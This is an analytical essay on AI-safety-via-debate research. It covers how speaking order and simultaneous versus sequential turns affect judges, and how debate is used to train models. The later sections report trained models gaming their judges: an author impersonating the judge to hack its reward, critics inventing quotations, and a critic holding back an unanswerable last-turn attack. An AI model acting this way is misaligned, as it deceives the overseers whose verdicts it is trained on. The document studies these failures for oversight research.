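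Every debate had six alternating turns. The debaters stated the facts without accusing anyone in the first two turns, made their accusations in the next two, and gave rebuttals in the last two. Each story's debate had 17 versions. One was plain, and in the others one side used jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to its opening point. Across all four tricks, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

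The effect associated with speaking order was much larger:

| Debates | Correct side spoke first | Correct side spoke second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (369 judges) | 63% right | 41% right | 22 points |
| Plain versions only (72 judges) | 75% right | 32% right | 43 points |

The researchers put the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference at about 12 to 32 points. Taken at face value, this is a strong primacy effect, whereas language-model judges in several experiments leaned towards the last speaker.

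Although the turns alternated, the second speaker gained no information from going second. For the accusations, the model was instructed to make an independent case and not to answer the other side. For the rebuttals, it received a fixed statement of the opponent's accusation rather than the opponent's own words, and it wasn't allowed to introduce new evidence. Each side therefore answered the other's accusation once and never its rebuttal. A simultaneous debate works the same way, so any effect of position here comes from reading order. If that effect is real, making debaters write simultaneously won't remove it. A second speaker who tailors a story or makes a new claim at the end might do better, but neither was possible in these debates.

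### Four stories, each in only one order

To balance the speaking order, the team had the correct side open in two stories and the wrong side in the other two. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* concludes that the effect of position is therefore free of confounding. The rhetorical tricks don't confound it, because both the first and the second speaker used them in every story. But each story kept the same order in all 17 of its versions, so the 22-point difference could reflect position, differences between the stories, or both.

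The accuracy figures for individual stories come from the 242 participants whose written explanations the team analyzed. The last column below gives the culprit's share of the guilty votes for the two suspects in the debate. These votes come from a website where people read the full stories and mark suspects as guilty or innocent.

| Story | Correct side spoke | Debate judges who were right | Culprit's share of website votes |
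|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | first | 72% | 84% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | first | 66% | 53% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | second | 51% | 86% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | second | 29% | 58% |

The correct side spoke second in both of the last two stories, but accuracy differed between them by 22 points. The choice of story can therefore affect accuracy as much as speaking order supposedly does.

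The published significance test (p < .001) treats the 369 verdicts as independent, but only four stories had a speaking order. If order made no difference and the stories were split into two pairs at random, the two with the highest accuracy would both land in the "correct side first" pair one time in six. A rough calculation that treats the four stories as the sample gives a difference of 29 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −20 to 78. The results from the plain debates are no more reliable, since there was only one such debate for each story. More participants would have made the accuracy for each story more precise, but would not have separated the effect of the story from the effect of speaking order.

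In a second result, judges chose the side using a rhetorical trick 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This isn't independent evidence that speaking order matters. Each story contributed to both figures, but the first speaker in a given story always accused the same suspect. If judges found that suspect more likely to be guilty, they would choose the side using the trick more often when it spoke first, even if order had no effect.

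The website votes offer some support for a real advantage, because they suggest that each pair contained one easy story and one hard one. The two easy stories, about the quarterback and the trophy, had nearly equal vote shares, but debate judges did 21 points better on the one in which the correct side opened. Of the two hard stories, they did 37 points better on the one about the necklace, where the correct side also opened. The plain debates with the correct side first weren't easier for six language models that judged them either. The models got 5 of 12 verdicts right on those and 8 of 12 on the others, though a bias towards the last speaker could produce the same pattern.

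However, a story that is hard to solve by reading can be easy to judge in a debate. The thief in the necklace story wore pointed heels that leave marks in carpet. Website readers had to notice this clue themselves, but in the debate the correct side could point it out. Among judges who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Hardly any judges cited physical evidence in the two stories where the correct side spoke second. Physical evidence may explain the high accuracy on the necklace story, but not on the quarterback story, where judges who cited it did slightly worse than the rest.

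These judges probably leaned towards the first speaker, but the 22-point difference is not a usable estimate of how much. Neither side's turns depend on the other's wording, so a follow-up could print each pair of turns in the opposite order for half the participants with little or no rewriting. With about 185 people reading each order, a true difference of 22 points would be roughly four times its standard error.

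### Why comparing the studies can't settle the question

Without an experiment that varied the format, it is tempting to compare the accuracy figures from the other four studies:

| Study | What debaters had seen of the current round | Debaters | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | nothing in openings; later, B saw A's turn | people | 84% | 74% |
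| Michael and colleagues | same | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | nothing | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | nothing | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |
| Rahman and colleagues | unclear for B | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |

The highest and lowest accuracy figures after debate both come from simultaneous formats. They are 30 points apart, so the questions, the judges and the debaters' access to evidence must matter a great deal. The way researchers combine verdicts also matters. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's judgements and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate reached 65%.

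The two most closely matched studies in the table tested language-model debaters on the same collection of stories with human judges. Judges were 88% accurate in Khan and colleagues' study, which used simultaneous turns, and 78% accurate in Michael and colleagues' study, which used the mixed format. But the debaters in the simultaneous study submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and their judges had passed a selection test. In the mixed-format study, about a third of the text that GPT-4 quoted was material it had already used. Any of these differences could account for the 10-point gap.

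Subtracting each study's consultancy result seems fairer, since both figures come from the same kinds of questions and judges. Debate then leads by 9 or 10 points in every row except the one with GPT-4. These similar margins don't necessarily mean that format hardly matters, because consultancy accuracy depends on how well a lone adviser can deceive. In the study by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time and dishonest GPT-4 consultants only 13%. That helps explain why debate was 10 points better than consultancy with people and 2 points worse with GPT-4, although the format was the same. The 10-point advantage is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 20.

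A randomised comparison would avoid these problems, and the mixed format suits it well. The debaters would write their openings blind, as before. For the later rounds, a coin flip would decide whether B sees A's new turn before writing. The judge already receives both turns together, so the timing wouldn't reveal which format was used.

Such an experiment would need more debates than Michael and colleagues collected between February and August 2023. It would need about 200 debates in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% accuracy, and about 900 to detect a difference between 80% and 85%. Language models could write the debates cheaply, but people would still have to judge them. The experimenter should also record whether the honest debater was A or B in each debate, because the format could have opposite effects in the two cases that cancel out in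 the average.

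## Language-model experiments that compared the two formats directly

Researchers can cheaply run the same debate in both formats when language models play the debaters and the judge. Two such experiments found no difference in how well the judge did between simultaneous and sequential turns. A third counted wins and found that the second speaker in a sequential debate usually won more than half the time.

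### Two comparisons that found no difference

Kenton and colleagues compared the formats as one of several checks on their main experiment. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, the debaters and judge had the same information, and the questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, science and school mathematics. The ninth used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, though only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions. These were the models of 2024, and today's are far more capable.

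Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential turns, and concluded that "the potential asymmetry is unimportant". Debaters wrote only one draft of each turn for this comparison, whereas in the main experiment they wrote four and submitted the most persuasive.

The result is evidence against a large effect on accuracy, but the test could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 percentage points. If a judge is right about 75% of the time, 128 questions per format give a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points on the difference between formats. Pooling the five tasks without an article reduces this to about 5 points, and using the same questions in both formats probably reduces it somewhat further.

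Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, ran a smaller comparison on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Instead of judge accuracy, they measured how much better a debater scores by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. The version they used is

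score difference = 2(*t* − *f*),

where *t* is the probability the judge gives to the debater's answer when the debater argues for the truth, and *f* is the same probability when it argues for the falsehood. In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, the judge reads the same transcript in both cases, so *f* = 1 − *t* and the score difference is 4*t* − 2. That makes it possible to convert the scores into the judge's average confidence in the right answer:

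| Condition | Score difference | Judge's average confidence in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no debate | 1.235 | 81% |
| Sequential, 2 turns | 1.387 | 85% |
| Sequential, 4 turns | 1.366 | 84% |
| Simultaneous, 2 turns | 1.383 | 85% |
| Simultaneous, 4 turns | 1.423 | 86% |

Neither the format nor the number of turns had a significant effect. The judge did nearly as well without any debate, which left little room for either to make a difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that extra turns should, in theory, matter only for problems higher up the polynomial hierarchy, so these problems may have been too simple to show an effect.

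### Why an extra reply may not help the judge

Kenton and colleagues also cut their debates from three rounds to one and again found no significant effect. One simultaneous round allows no replies, three simultaneous rounds allow four, and three sequential rounds allow five. If the first four replies had no measurable effect on the judge, it isn't surprising that the fifth, which the sequential format adds, had none either.

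One possible reason is that the opening statements already give judges enough to answer many of the questions. A judge who can find the answer in a well-chosen quotation doesn't need a rebuttal of the other side. Kenton and colleagues note that the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments on science-fiction stories did no better with more rounds, and did better with the debaters' quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together.

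Weak judges may also fail to use a good rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge still sided with the opponent.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) describes a similar problem in debates about code, logic and mathematics. In the pairings where debate failed, the judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Further rebuttals after the critic's opening speech added nothing. But the critic had read the proposed solution before giving that speech, so even the shortest debate contained one reply. The result therefore doesn't show that the critic could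 have written its speech without seeing the solution.

The dishonest debaters may also have made little use of the chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained the debater models to be honest, among other things, which may make them worse at defending a wrong answer. A model that is bad at adapting a false argument to its opponent's points gains little from hearing them first.

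These explanations all depend on the questions and the models. The extra reply could be more valuable than it was here if the judge checked arguments properly, or if the answer to the question didn't fit into an opening statement.

### The second speaker's advantage on subjective questions

Carro and colleagues looked at who won debates on questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating in an exam or whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They began with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which each tested model's view stayed the same when they reworded the question.

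GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another in all six pairings, with three turns each of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. In the sequential format, each pair debated every question twice, with each model opening once, for a total of 290 debates per pair.

If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of the 290, and would win 162 or more by chance only about one time in forty. The second speaker won significantly more than half in five of the six pairings. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates, so few of them may have been close enough for speaking order to change the winner.

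The significance test treats the 290 debates as independent, although they cover only 145 questions. If the second speaker tends to win both debates on a question or neither, the total number of wins varies more by chance than the test assumes. If the two results always matched, the second speaker would need about 169 wins to reach the same level of significance.

Carro and colleagues also calculated an Elo rating for each model in each format. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins.

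| Debater | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

The ratings are similar in the two formats, except that the bottom two models, GPT-4o and Gemini, change places. With simultaneous turns, GPT-4o leads Gemini by 53 points and would be expected to win about 58% of their debates. With sequential turns, Gemini leads by 6 points, which is nearly even. Gemini may make better use of the chance to reply, but a difference this small could also have other causes.

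The second speaker could have had an advantage even though the ratings were similar. Every model opened half of its sequential debates, so any such advantage would have helped each model about as often as it hurt.

### How both results can hold

The same cancellation can hide an order effect from anyone who looks only at accuracy. Suppose a judge reads 200 sequential debates, and the correct side speaks first in 100 and second in 100.

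| | Right verdicts, correct side first | Right verdicts, correct side second | Accuracy | Second speaker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order has no effect | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 75% | 50% |
| Order favours the second speaker | 65 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 75% | 60% |

In the second row, the second speaker wins 85 debates when it is right and 35 when it is wrong, for a total of 120 wins out of 200. The judge is still right in 150 debates.

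Kenton and colleagues balanced their debates so that Bob, who spoke second in the sequential format, had the right answer about half the time. Their result is what we would expect if speaking second made no difference, but also if Bob won 60% of the sequential debates. To distinguish these possibilities, they would need to compare how often Bob won in each format.

The score that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used has the same limitation, because it can be the same whether or not speaking order matters. Suppose a debater always opens, and the judge's confidence in the right answer is 65% when the correct side speaks first and 85% when it speaks second. When this debater argues for the truth, *t* is 0.65. When it argues for the falsehood, the correct side speaks second, so the judge is 85% confident in the right answer and *f* is 0.15. The score difference is 2(0.65 − 0.15) = 1. If order had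 no effect, the difference would also be 2(0.75 − 0.25) = 1.

The effects cancel exactly only if accuracy rises as much when the correct side speaks second as it falls when the wrong side does. It may be more realistic to assume that speaking second multiplies a debater's odds of winning by a fixed factor, say 5/3. A correct side with odds of 3 to 1 (75%) would then have odds of 5 to 1 (83%) when speaking second and 1.8 to 1 (64%) when speaking first. Average accuracy would fall from 75% to about 74%, and the second speaker would win about 60% of debates. An experiment comparing separate sets of debates would need roughly 20,000 in each format for an 80% chance of detecting that loss of accuracy, but a few hundred debates would be enough to notice the 60% win rate.

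Few experimenters report accuracy separately for each speaking position. In a discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, one commenter recalls that in prior work "we just averaged between orderings in debate and used accuracy".

Rahman and colleagues used language models to judge claims about COVID-19 and the climate, and split their results by whether the correct debater spoke first. Speaking order affected GPT-4o's accuracy more than that of Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily less sensitive to order.

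### Which side the second speaker was defending

The methods used by Carro and colleagues suggest that the second speaker may often have had the easier side to defend, which could also explain its wins in their experiment.

The opener of each sequential debate had usually picked its stance to suit a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the opener's own beliefs. In one case, a model that put duty before retribution was told to expect a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. But the judge who decided the debate had no such personality and was instructed to be objective. When the opener had given up the stance it believed in to please the described judge, the second speaker had to defend that stance.

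One of the questions asks whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. Suppose the real debate judge always sides with refusing the bribe, whoever argues for it and in whatever order. Models A and B debate the question twice, and each opens once:

| What the two openers choose | First debate | Second debate | Second speaker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defend taking the bribe | A defends taking it, B replies for refusing | B defends taking it, A replies for refusing | 2 of 2 |
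| Both defend refusing it | A defends refusing it, B replies for taking | B defends refusing it, A replies for taking | 0 of 2 |
| A defends taking it and B refusing it | A defends taking it, B replies for refusing | B defends refusing it, A replies for taking | 1 of 2 |

Speaking order doesn't affect the judge's decisions in this example, yet the second speaker wins every debate in the first row. If the first speaker chooses the unpopular side more often than the popular one, the second speaker will win more than half of all debates.

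Carro and colleagues argue in their appendix that the pattern can't come from how the stances were assigned, because each model argued both stances and opened at least once. Having each model do both makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't balance the stances between first and second speakers. In the first row of the table, both models argue both stances, and the first speaker still defends the bribe every time. They also write in their methods section that when the two openers chose opposite stances, each model kept its stance in both debates.

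The problem looks serious because, in the paper's simultaneous debates, every model did better when it argued for what it believed. The real judge therefore seems to have favoured the stances that openers tended to abandon.

The judge also rarely changed its mind about a question. In the simultaneous debates, both models in each pairing argued both sides, and the researchers swapped the page order. On average, the judge still gave 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on a question to the same stance. If it was just as consistent in the sequential debates and order had no effect, the second speaker's win rate would depend on how often the opener took the less popular stance:

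| Share of debates in which the opener took the less popular stance | Second speaker's expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 80% | 71% |

If the openers had taken the worse side about 60% of the time, that would have been enough to produce a significant advantage for the second speaker.

Speaking order may still have had an effect, since the second speaker had an extra reply and the last word, and language-model judges have often favoured whatever came last. But the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from order and how much from the choice of stance. Carro and colleagues leave open how the choice of stance affects win rates.

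They could check this without running new debates, using only the questions on which the two openers chose opposite stances, as in the last row of the bribe example. Each stance then comes first once and second once, so a judge who cares only about the stance gives the second speaker exactly half the wins. If the second speaker wins well over half of these debates, order must be responsible. They would also need the win rate of the argument printed second in the simultaneous debates to separate the effect of hearing the opponent first from the effect of appearing second on the page.

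Carro and colleagues gave this result as their reason for using simultaneous turns in their 2026 study. The precaution was reasonable, but the 2025 experiment is weaker evidence for it than its p-values suggest.

### Discussions among several models

Researchers have also compared simultaneous and sequential turns in "multi-agent debate", where several models discuss a question and usually try to agree on an answer. There is often no judge, and the models can change their answers. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), simultaneous turns reduce ordering bias but make the results harder to combine, because someone has to reconcile conflicting or redundant contributions.

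*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) tested whether models engage more with each other when they can read messages from the current round. Three models with 3 to 21 billion parameters discussed how 20 world events might affect US core inflation. They discussed each event five times per condition, with two rounds per discussion. In the same-round condition, the second model read the first model's message before writing, and the third read both. In the earlier-round condition, no model saw messages from the current round, but all three could read the round 1 messages in round 2.

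| Measure | What it counts | Same round visible | Earlier round visible | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer references | share of turns that name another model and contain "agree", "disagree", "challenge" or "support" | 0.320 | 0.282 | 0.07 |
| Argument diversity | how little the responses overlap in vocabulary | 0.663 | 0.640 | 0.16 |
| Consensus | how much the spread of the forecasts shrinks between rounds | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.80 |

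None of these differences is statistically significant, and none of the measures tests whether a claim or forecast was right. A model that writes "I agree with Agent A" scores as many peer references as one that finds an error in Agent A's reasoning. Two responses can also use very different words to make the same mistake, or agree on a bad forecast.

The same-round condition may have had a higher rate of references simply because more of its turns had a visible message to refer to. In each of the two rounds, two of the three models could see a peer's message, for a total of four turns out of six. In the earlier-round condition, only the three turns in round 2 came after a visible message. If the other turns contained no references, models referred to a peer in about 48% of the turns with a visible message in the same-round condition, and in about 56% in the earlier-round condition.

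The same-round condition also differs from the sequential format of AI debate. Models in that condition could no longer see round 1 once round 2 began, while the second speaker in a sequential debate can read everything said so far. Zargari Marandi therefore changed two things at once, showing models the current round and hiding the previous one.

When models are free to agree, the second speaker can defer to the first. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared discussions in which models gave verdicts simultaneously with discussions in which they took turns. The models agreed much more often when they took turns. When Claude spoke first, Claude and GPT agreed within one round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 40% when GPT spoke first. GPT adopted Claude's verdicts far more readily than Claude adopted GPT's, so the effect of speaking order depended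 on which model went second.

*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured both influence and accuracy, so it can show whether speaking order has an effect that accuracy scores miss. Each group had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, and the study tested ten combinations of models on about 800 multiple-choice questions. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, with the strong model either first or last. The majority answer in the final round counted as the group's answer.

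Xu and colleagues first asked each model for its answer alone. When the strong and weak models disagreed and the group settled on one of their two answers, it chose the strong model's answer 58.8% of the time if that model spoke last and 79.8% if it spoke first. These cases made up about 45% of the questions, so the group chose the strong model's answer on roughly 9 more questions in every 100 when that model spoke first. Group accuracy rose only from 66.4% to 68.8%, partly because the strong model wasn't always right when the two disagreed.

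Xu and colleagues found an advantage for the first speaker, while Carro and colleagues found one for the second. The results probably differ because later speakers in a group discussion often adopt what they have just read. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model to be less agreeable, it recovered almost half of the influence it had lost by speaking last. Carro and colleagues instructed their debaters never to concede, so the second speaker could use the opponent's argument only to attack it.

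Xu and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who had models write their views independently and then changed the order in which the group read them. Views read later had more influence. Speaking first can therefore be an advantage when later speakers are free to agree, even if models reading the discussion give more weight to what comes last.

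## Speaking order when debate is used to train models

Nearly all the debaters in the experiments so far were models with no training in debate, and such a model may waste its final turn by repeating itself. But Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, which rewards them for whatever wins. If a certain kind of final turn wins slightly more often, the model learns to use it more. A choice of format that made no difference to the judge before training could therefore lead to very different results afterwards.

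### How training enlarges a small advantage

In a hypothetical debate setup, the critic speaks last. The judge sides with it in 50% of debates when it raises only errors it has found, and in 55% when it adds one it has made up. Before training, the critic makes up an error in one debate out of fifty, which raises its overall win rate by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for any affordable experiment to detect. Training samples many versions of the final turn and reinforces those that score best. Versions with a made-up error score better on average, so they become more common until nearly every debate contains a made-up error.

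Training increases the last speaker's advantage only where it depends on what they write, through tailored rebuttals and claims made too late for the opponent to answer. If the judge gives 10 extra points to any final turn, every version of that turn gets them, so the bonus doesn't reinforce one version over another.

A fixed advantage can still harm training if it is large. Suppose a correct solution normally gets 60% of the judge's votes and a wrong one gets 30%. If the program polls the judge eight times per debate, the gap is nearly twice the random variation in the vote share, so the model writing the solutions gets a usable signal. Against a critic that wins almost every debate, the vote shares might fall to 4% and 2%. The random variation is then about three times the gap, and the model learns very little from each debate.

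Telling the model to behave well may not help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a different study from the 2024 comparison of the two formats, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it only when the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

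### What each format asks of self-play

With simultaneous turns, both debaters have the same job, so one model can play both sides with the same prompt and apply what it learns on one side to the other. Opening and replying are different jobs when turns are sequential. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to do both, and point out that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. Using two separate models would avoid this but take twice the memory.

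The 2018 paper warned that simultaneous turns might be harder to learn. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, points out that they turn debate into a game of imperfect information. The best strategy in such a game may be to mix arguments at random, and self-play can cycle between arguments instead of finding the right mixture. In the earlier example, Alice could cite a statistic or a witness. If she learns to cite the statistic, Bob learns to attack it. She then switches to the witness, he follows, and she goes back to the statistic. If Bob replies after hearing her, he needs only one good answer to each argument, and she can settle on the argument that best withstands his answer.

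Simultaneous turns are quicker to generate because neither debater has to wait for the other, so three rounds take three steps instead of six. If the debate has only one round, the trainer can also reuse arguments. Pairing each of eight arguments for one answer with each of eight for the other makes 64 different debates from 16 texts. In a sequential debate, each reply is written for one opening, so 64 debates from eight openings require 72 texts. The judge has to read all 64 debates either way. Radhakrishnan considered pairing arguments like this to select the most persuasive ones, but found that testing each against a placeholder opponent worked well enough.

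The trainer also has to decide which turn deserves the credit for a win. Arnesen and colleagues did this by branching each two-round debate:

1. One debater, the target, writes two versions of its opening. The opponent writes one opening, which both versions share.
2. In each of the two resulting debates, the target writes two versions of its second turn, and the opponent again writes one.
3. The judge reads the four finished transcripts and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
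4. Each second turn gets the score of its own transcript, and each opening gets the average of the two transcripts that contain it.

This produces three pairs of competing turns per debate. Training then makes the better turn in each pair more likely, by an amount that depends on the difference in their scores.

In a simultaneous debate, two versions of a debater's final turn are judged against the same opposing text, because the opponent wrote without seeing either. Any difference in their scores comes from the versions themselves or from noise in the judge. In a sequential debate, this is true only for the last speaker. If the opener writes two versions of its last turn, the opponent replies to each separately, and one version may look better only because the reply to it was weak. The opener therefore needs more samples to learn as well as the last speaker.

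Kenton and colleagues face this difficulty in their sequential format. For each training problem, their program picks one turn at random and generates the earlier turns once. It then generates several versions of the chosen turn, continues the debate from each version to the end, and trains the model only on the chosen turn. When that turn is a critique, all the versions respond to the same solution, but each version of a solution gets a different critique.

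### Early training with simultaneous turns

The first two studies that trained language models to debate both used simultaneous turns. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2, a 2023 model, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. Models in the company's earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's and tried to anticipate the obvious objections. The winner's reward was the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser's was the negative of that difference.

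The debaters became more persuasive with training. The judge trained alongside them, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 steps, while a judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%. But stronger debaters had no clear effect on the accuracy of any given judge, so the improvement probably came from training the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues gave the debaters a second simultaneous round, in which each could answer the other's opening. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using a version of GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, which they had first taught to imitate human judges and then kept fixed. The fully trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with two trained debaters than with two untrained ones, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story.

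This gain doesn't seem to have come from rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues trained another model for one-round debates, where nobody can reply, and the judge was just as accurate. They also trained models to persuade without an opponent, then had the judge read arguments for both answers that these models wrote without seeing each other's text. The judge was 75% accurate, compared with 77% for two-round debates. As in the experiments with untrained debaters, the quotations may have mattered more than the replies.

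In both studies, neither side ever spoke last on its own. The studies show that models can learn to debate with simultaneous turns, but they don't show what a model does when training rewards it for speaking last.

### Training against a critic who speaks last

Kenton and colleagues trained their models in the author–critic format. The author and the critic were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. On its own, the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, which resembled those in a competition for strong school mathematicians. The author's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

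The study compares three orders: the author's solution alone (A), the solution and a critique (AB), and the solution, a critique, and the author's rebuttal (ABA). The judge votes eight times, and the author and critic share the reward in proportion to the votes. In ABA, the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

Unlike most earlier debate experiments, this work aims to train the author to write better solutions. In a post about the work, the team explains that it keeps only the author's first turn when it puts the model to use. The critique and rebuttal are there to make the reward more accurate, so a critic may lie as long as the author's solutions improve. The main measure of success is therefore how many problems the author solves, and judge accuracy matters as a means to that end.

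The table gives the share of held-out problems that the author solved at the best point in training:

| Training reward | Who has the last word | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone (A) | author | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique (AB) | critic | 74.7% |
| Program checks the answer against the known one | nobody argues | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on verified answers. In A, the author's accuracy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising, a pattern known as reward hacking. The author learned to insert passages in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent who approved the solution. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. In AB, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the 2-point difference because,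 on a task without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

The evidence for those 2 points is weaker than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that AB had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained AB at a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the author's solutions. Slower learning could therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking.

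### Why the critic needed a word limit

AB worked only when the length of the critique was limited. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The author's accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect if its solutions lost whether or not they were right.

In the paper, the team attributes the critic's advantage to the judge's preference for long texts, and in the post, to the critic seeing the solution before writing. The two explanations are compatible. With limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, the critic still read the solution before writing and still spoke last, but it no longer won nearly everything. To dominate this judge, the critic therefore needed room to write at length as well as the second turn. At 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the author's accuracy held steady.

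A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, but in one debate from the AB runs, about 70 words were enough. The author had mistaken a condition on the slope of a curve for a condition on where the curve crosses zero. The critic explained that the author's supposed minimum could never occur, and the judge ruled against the solution.

Convincing the judge of the truth was also hard for a critic with the last word. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic and rewarded it when the judge reached the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions as right or wrong itself. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change for a good explanation to be rewarded reliably.

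### Giving the author the last word

With the standard judge, adding a rebuttal by the author made no difference in preliminary runs. The judge's verdicts were already reliable in AB, so there was little room for a third turn to improve them.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving a problem itself. The order now mattered, with the judge's verdicts tracking the truth best in ABA, next best in AB and worst in A. The author's accuracy followed the same ranking. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal (ABA) produced an author nearly as accurate as training with the standard judge in AB.

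The transcripts are less encouraging than the ranking. In AB with the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. The judge could have checked the quotations against the solution, which was in the transcript, but the critic easily swayed it.

In ABA, the critic behaved much as it had in AB, and the prospect of a rebuttal evidently didn't deter it from bluffing. The author used the rebuttal to escalate, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than in AB. Perhaps the judge went back to the solution when the author flatly denied an accusation, but treated an unanswered one as settled.

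ABA differs from AB in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't establish that the author should have the last word when the judge is weak. ABA moves the last word from the critic to the author, but it also adds a turn, so the judge reads more text from a stronger model. The judge's instructions also differ, since only the ABA version includes warnings to ignore who spoke last and to be critical of the author's rebuttal. And because the program picks the turn to train at random, the first solution and the critic's turn each get half the training in AB but only a third in ABA. Less practice at bluffing could have helped the judge even if the rebuttal had no effect.

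The study also did not include a simultaneous format for comparison. Only the solution and the first critique have to be sequential, so any later round could have been simultaneous.

### What other author–critic studies add

Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained an author and a critic on mathematics problems. The critic spoke last in both formats they tried, AB (author, then critic) and ABAB, which adds a rebuttal from the author and a reply from the critic. The author solved more problems as training went on, but in ABAB the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

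In the transcripts, the critic learned to exploit its final turn. It first said the solution appeared correct, which left the author nothing to rebut, then used its last turn to declare the solution wrong in harsh, emotional language. The same pattern appeared with a small judge and, more slowly, with a stronger one. These are illustrative runs from a single random seed, but they show more directly than any other result that training can teach a model to save an attack until nobody can answer it.

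The author improved even as the judge got worse. As long as a correct solution had a somewhat better chance than a wrong one, the author had an incentive to write correct ones. Training can therefore work for a while despite a large advantage for the critic, provided the signal doesn't vanish as in the example with 4% and 2%. These problems were easier for the model than those in the Gemini study. The model could already solve most of them before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

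Wells and colleagues suggest simultaneous final statements as a remedy, but these would not stop a critic from agreeing with the solution until its closing statement and then attacking it. The author would have no accusation to answer in its own closing statement and no turn left afterward. Simultaneous closings only prevent the critic from fitting its last turn to the author's. Banning new accusations in the final turn, or letting the author rebut them afterward, would address the problem more directly.

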